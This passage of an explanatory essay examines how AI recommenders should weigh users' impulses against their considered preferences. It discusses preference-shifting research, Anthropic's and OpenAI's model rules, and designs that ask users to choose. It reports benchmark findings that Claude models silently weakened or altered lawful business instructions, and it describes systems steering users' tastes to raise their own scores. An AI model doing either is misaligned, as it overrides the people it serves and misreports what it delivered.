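Even if this objection is right, some choices are still mistakes. If the parent taps an advertisement by accident, or shares a story that she wrongly thinks is true, her choice doesn't show what she wanted, and she would say so. An observer can identify these mistakes without first deciding what she should prefer. Temptation is a harder case because she may know all the facts and want two incompatible things. Sugden proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want, including when they change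 their minds. This protects people from paternalism, but it offers less help to someone who wants protection from her own later choices.

### When the AI changes the preferences it is judged by

Both methods assume that a person's preferences don't change while the AI learns them. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when preferences change, using a mathematical framework in which the AI's actions can change them.

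Suppose the parent could have either of two feeds for a year. The first leaves her tastes alone. The second gradually turns her into someone who loves celebrity gossip. The scores show how good each feed looks by her present tastes and by those she would have at the end of the year.

| Feed | By her present tastes | By her tastes after a year of it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her tastes alone | 6 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
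| Makes her love gossip | 2 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |

A system designed to maximize her satisfaction at the end of the year would choose the gossip, because changing her is the easiest way to get a high score. It could do this without any intention to manipulate her.

Judging both feeds by her present tastes avoids this, but the rule that stops a feed from teaching her to love gossip would also stop one from teaching her to love something new like opera. It would also hold her to this year's tastes forever, much like the Anchoring Problem that Lang described. The system could instead act only if the result is better by every set of preferences she might have. That is safe, but it would rule out almost anything worthwhile.

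Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious. They also considered making the system plan only a short way ahead, so that it gains little by changing someone slowly. This helps partly, but it also prevents the system from helping people with long-term goals, such as learning the piano.

Feeds seem able to change people in lasting ways. In a seven-week experiment published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. For people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on increased engagement and moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction. Turning it off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm led people to follow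 new political accounts, which they kept following afterward. Someone studying those accounts later would take them as evidence of the users' preferences, although the algorithm had helped create those preferences.

This is a problem for Forethought's plan to ask people days or weeks later what they are glad to have seen. The delay filters out passing impulses, but it also gives the recommender longer to change the person who answers. The periodic interviews might catch this if they included a question about the change itself, such as whether she is happy to have become so interested in gossip. But she might say yes because of the gossip feed.

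Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) think preferences are the wrong target for AI. A preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking, and some values may not be measurable on a common scale. The parent may value both her sister's calls and her children's bedtime without being able to say how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The researchers propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

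What we expect from people who help us already depends on their role. A librarian should find the novel a reader asks for without commenting on her reading habits, while a coach she has hired to help her finish a degree may reasonably ask why she is reading novels. If the same were true of AI, a general assistant and a screen-time app could treat the same parent differently without either having to know her true preferences. It would be hard to agree on the standards for each role, because companies, users and users' families want different things from a recommender. At present, the companies write most of the rules.

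### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Two of those companies have published rules on whether their models should serve people's impulses or their considered preferences. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and in October OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its GPT models should behave.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
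|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection | If a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to learn, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose |
| Engagement | People should return to Claude because it benefits them, as they would to a trusted friend, and not out of compulsion | GPT should not optimize for immediate approval or take the place of human relationships |
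| Intent | Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider people's deeper goals and well-being | GPT should consider what users might think on reflection, but not treat its prediction as their decision |

Suppose the parent asks an assistant to write a bedtime story so she can finish her emails. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude can write it unless there is reason to think she wouldn't endorse relying on Claude for this. If she had once said she wanted to get better at making up stories, both companies would have their models take that into account. Under OpenAI's more specific rule, the model would then mention the conflict and let her decide.

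OpenAI is also more explicit about the danger of guessing what users want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. OpenAI wants GPT to point out, when appropriate, that a user might regret sending an angry email, without acting as though she had already decided not to send it. To avoid flattery, GPT may take a particular perspective if a user asks for it, but shouldn't assume she wants one based on what it thinks she would like to hear, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026).

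The difference partly reflects how the companies think about their models' values. OpenAI has written that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of the good, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Anthropic puts more weight on Claude's character and its care for people's long-term well-being. This gives Claude more reason to notice when a request isn't good for someone, but also more opportunity to be paternalistic. Anthropic tries to limit the paternalism by telling Claude not to moralize, and generally to favor people's autonomy when a legal choice endangers only themselves.

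The most useful example for this question is in OpenAI's Model Spec. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, describes a user who had asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. Placing the order would ignore the earlier request, and flatly refusing would enforce it too strictly. GPT should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That applies here too, since the user had stated the rule clearly and only a dessert is at stake.

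Models don't always follow their written rules. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed desirable behavior in 68.7% of evaluations overall, but in only 45.9% of those on learning and skill development, the weakest area. In that area, they avoided undesirable behavior only 16.3% of the time. An AI judge did the scoring, and in 83.3% of the cases that human experts reviewed, most of them agreed with it. The users were simulated, and real ones might be annoyed by an assistant that kept trying to teach them.

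Models also sometimes substitute their own judgment without saying so. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business tasks, such as writing up payment terms a company had already negotiated, and measured how often they weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, Claude admitted to substituting its own judgment in about three-quarters of cases.

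Some of the changes may have been improvements, since a softer contract term or a more cautious personnel policy could save a company trouble. But the user can't accept or reject a change she doesn't know about. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not pass off a watered-down result as full help, so the findings suggest a gap between the company's stated values and its models' conduct. The findings concern office documents, and it isn't known whether Claude would rewrite someone's personal goals as readily.

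### Letting the person decide which side to revise

The lava-cake question points to a third option. The system can show the user both her earlier request and her present one, then let her change her behavior, change the value, or call tonight an exception. That way, it doesn't have to decide which request shows what she really wants. It might ask the parent, "You said you wanted to stop after an hour, and it has been an hour. Do you want to stop, carry on tonight, or change the limit?"

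Asking the parent avoids the main weakness of preference purification, because it doesn't assume that she already has one consistent underlying preference. If Infante and colleagues are right, she may have no settled view on how to divide her evening until she has to choose, and asking gives her a chance to form one. It also lets her correct a system that has misread her, which she can't do with either of the methods that don't ask.

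Kleinberg and colleagues note that enforced breaks fit naturally into their model, and the earlier example shows why even a plain pause could help. In the worst version of the feed, the parent watched for three hours and got no value from it. Suppose the phone pauses after one video in ten, on average, and lets her reflective self decide whether to continue. The number of unwanted videos falls from 40 to about 7. Her evening total drops from 180 minutes to 82, and its value rises from 0 to about 33 points. If she taps past half of the pauses without thinking, the total is 98 minutes and the value is 27 points.

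The arithmetic is based on the assumption that pauses have no downside for her and that she answers as her reflective self whenever she stops to think. But some people in the phone trials often overrode their own limits. She is also asked the question while she is on the sofa at nine o'clock, with the video in front of her and a motive to dismiss limits as silly. A choice made then isn't clearly more reflective than the scrolling it interrupts.

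Asking the parent on Sunday morning would give her calmer self more influence, but the designer would then be choosing which self gets to answer. Letting the parent make that choice would partly solve this. She could decide on Sunday that changes to her limit take effect the next day, while exceptions take effect at once. She could then still make an exception for the night, but she couldn't abolish the rule in the middle of a video.

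The wording of the question also favors either the rule or the behavior. "Is this an intended exception?" treats the earlier rule as the standard and the cake as the departure, while "Do you still want this rule?" treats the cake as the standard and puts the rule in doubt. A company could learn which wording keeps people watching. Varying the order of the options and requiring the same number of taps for each would be fairer.

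A recommender makes hundreds of ranking decisions in an evening, so it can't ask about each one. A parent who had to approve them all would soon accept whatever came first. The system therefore needs a default to follow between questions. Her most recent deliberate instruction is a reasonable choice because she can see and change it, whereas she can't dispute a hidden estimate of her ideal self. Her behavior can still suggest that the instruction is out of date. If she makes an exception every night for a month, the system should ask her about the instruction instead of quietly dropping it or repeating the same reminder.

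Asking people whether to revise their values or their behavior works better when the conflict is within their own lives than when it involves other people's interests. If the parent decides that an hour with her children is too much to expect of herself, the system has respected her decision, but her children may have wanted the hour. Forethought concedes that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world. Someone whose prejudice conflicts with their commitment to fairness can also close the gap by giving up on fairness. An AI advisor can more readily accept that the parent has changed her mind about her own evenings than help her act on a change that harms someone else.
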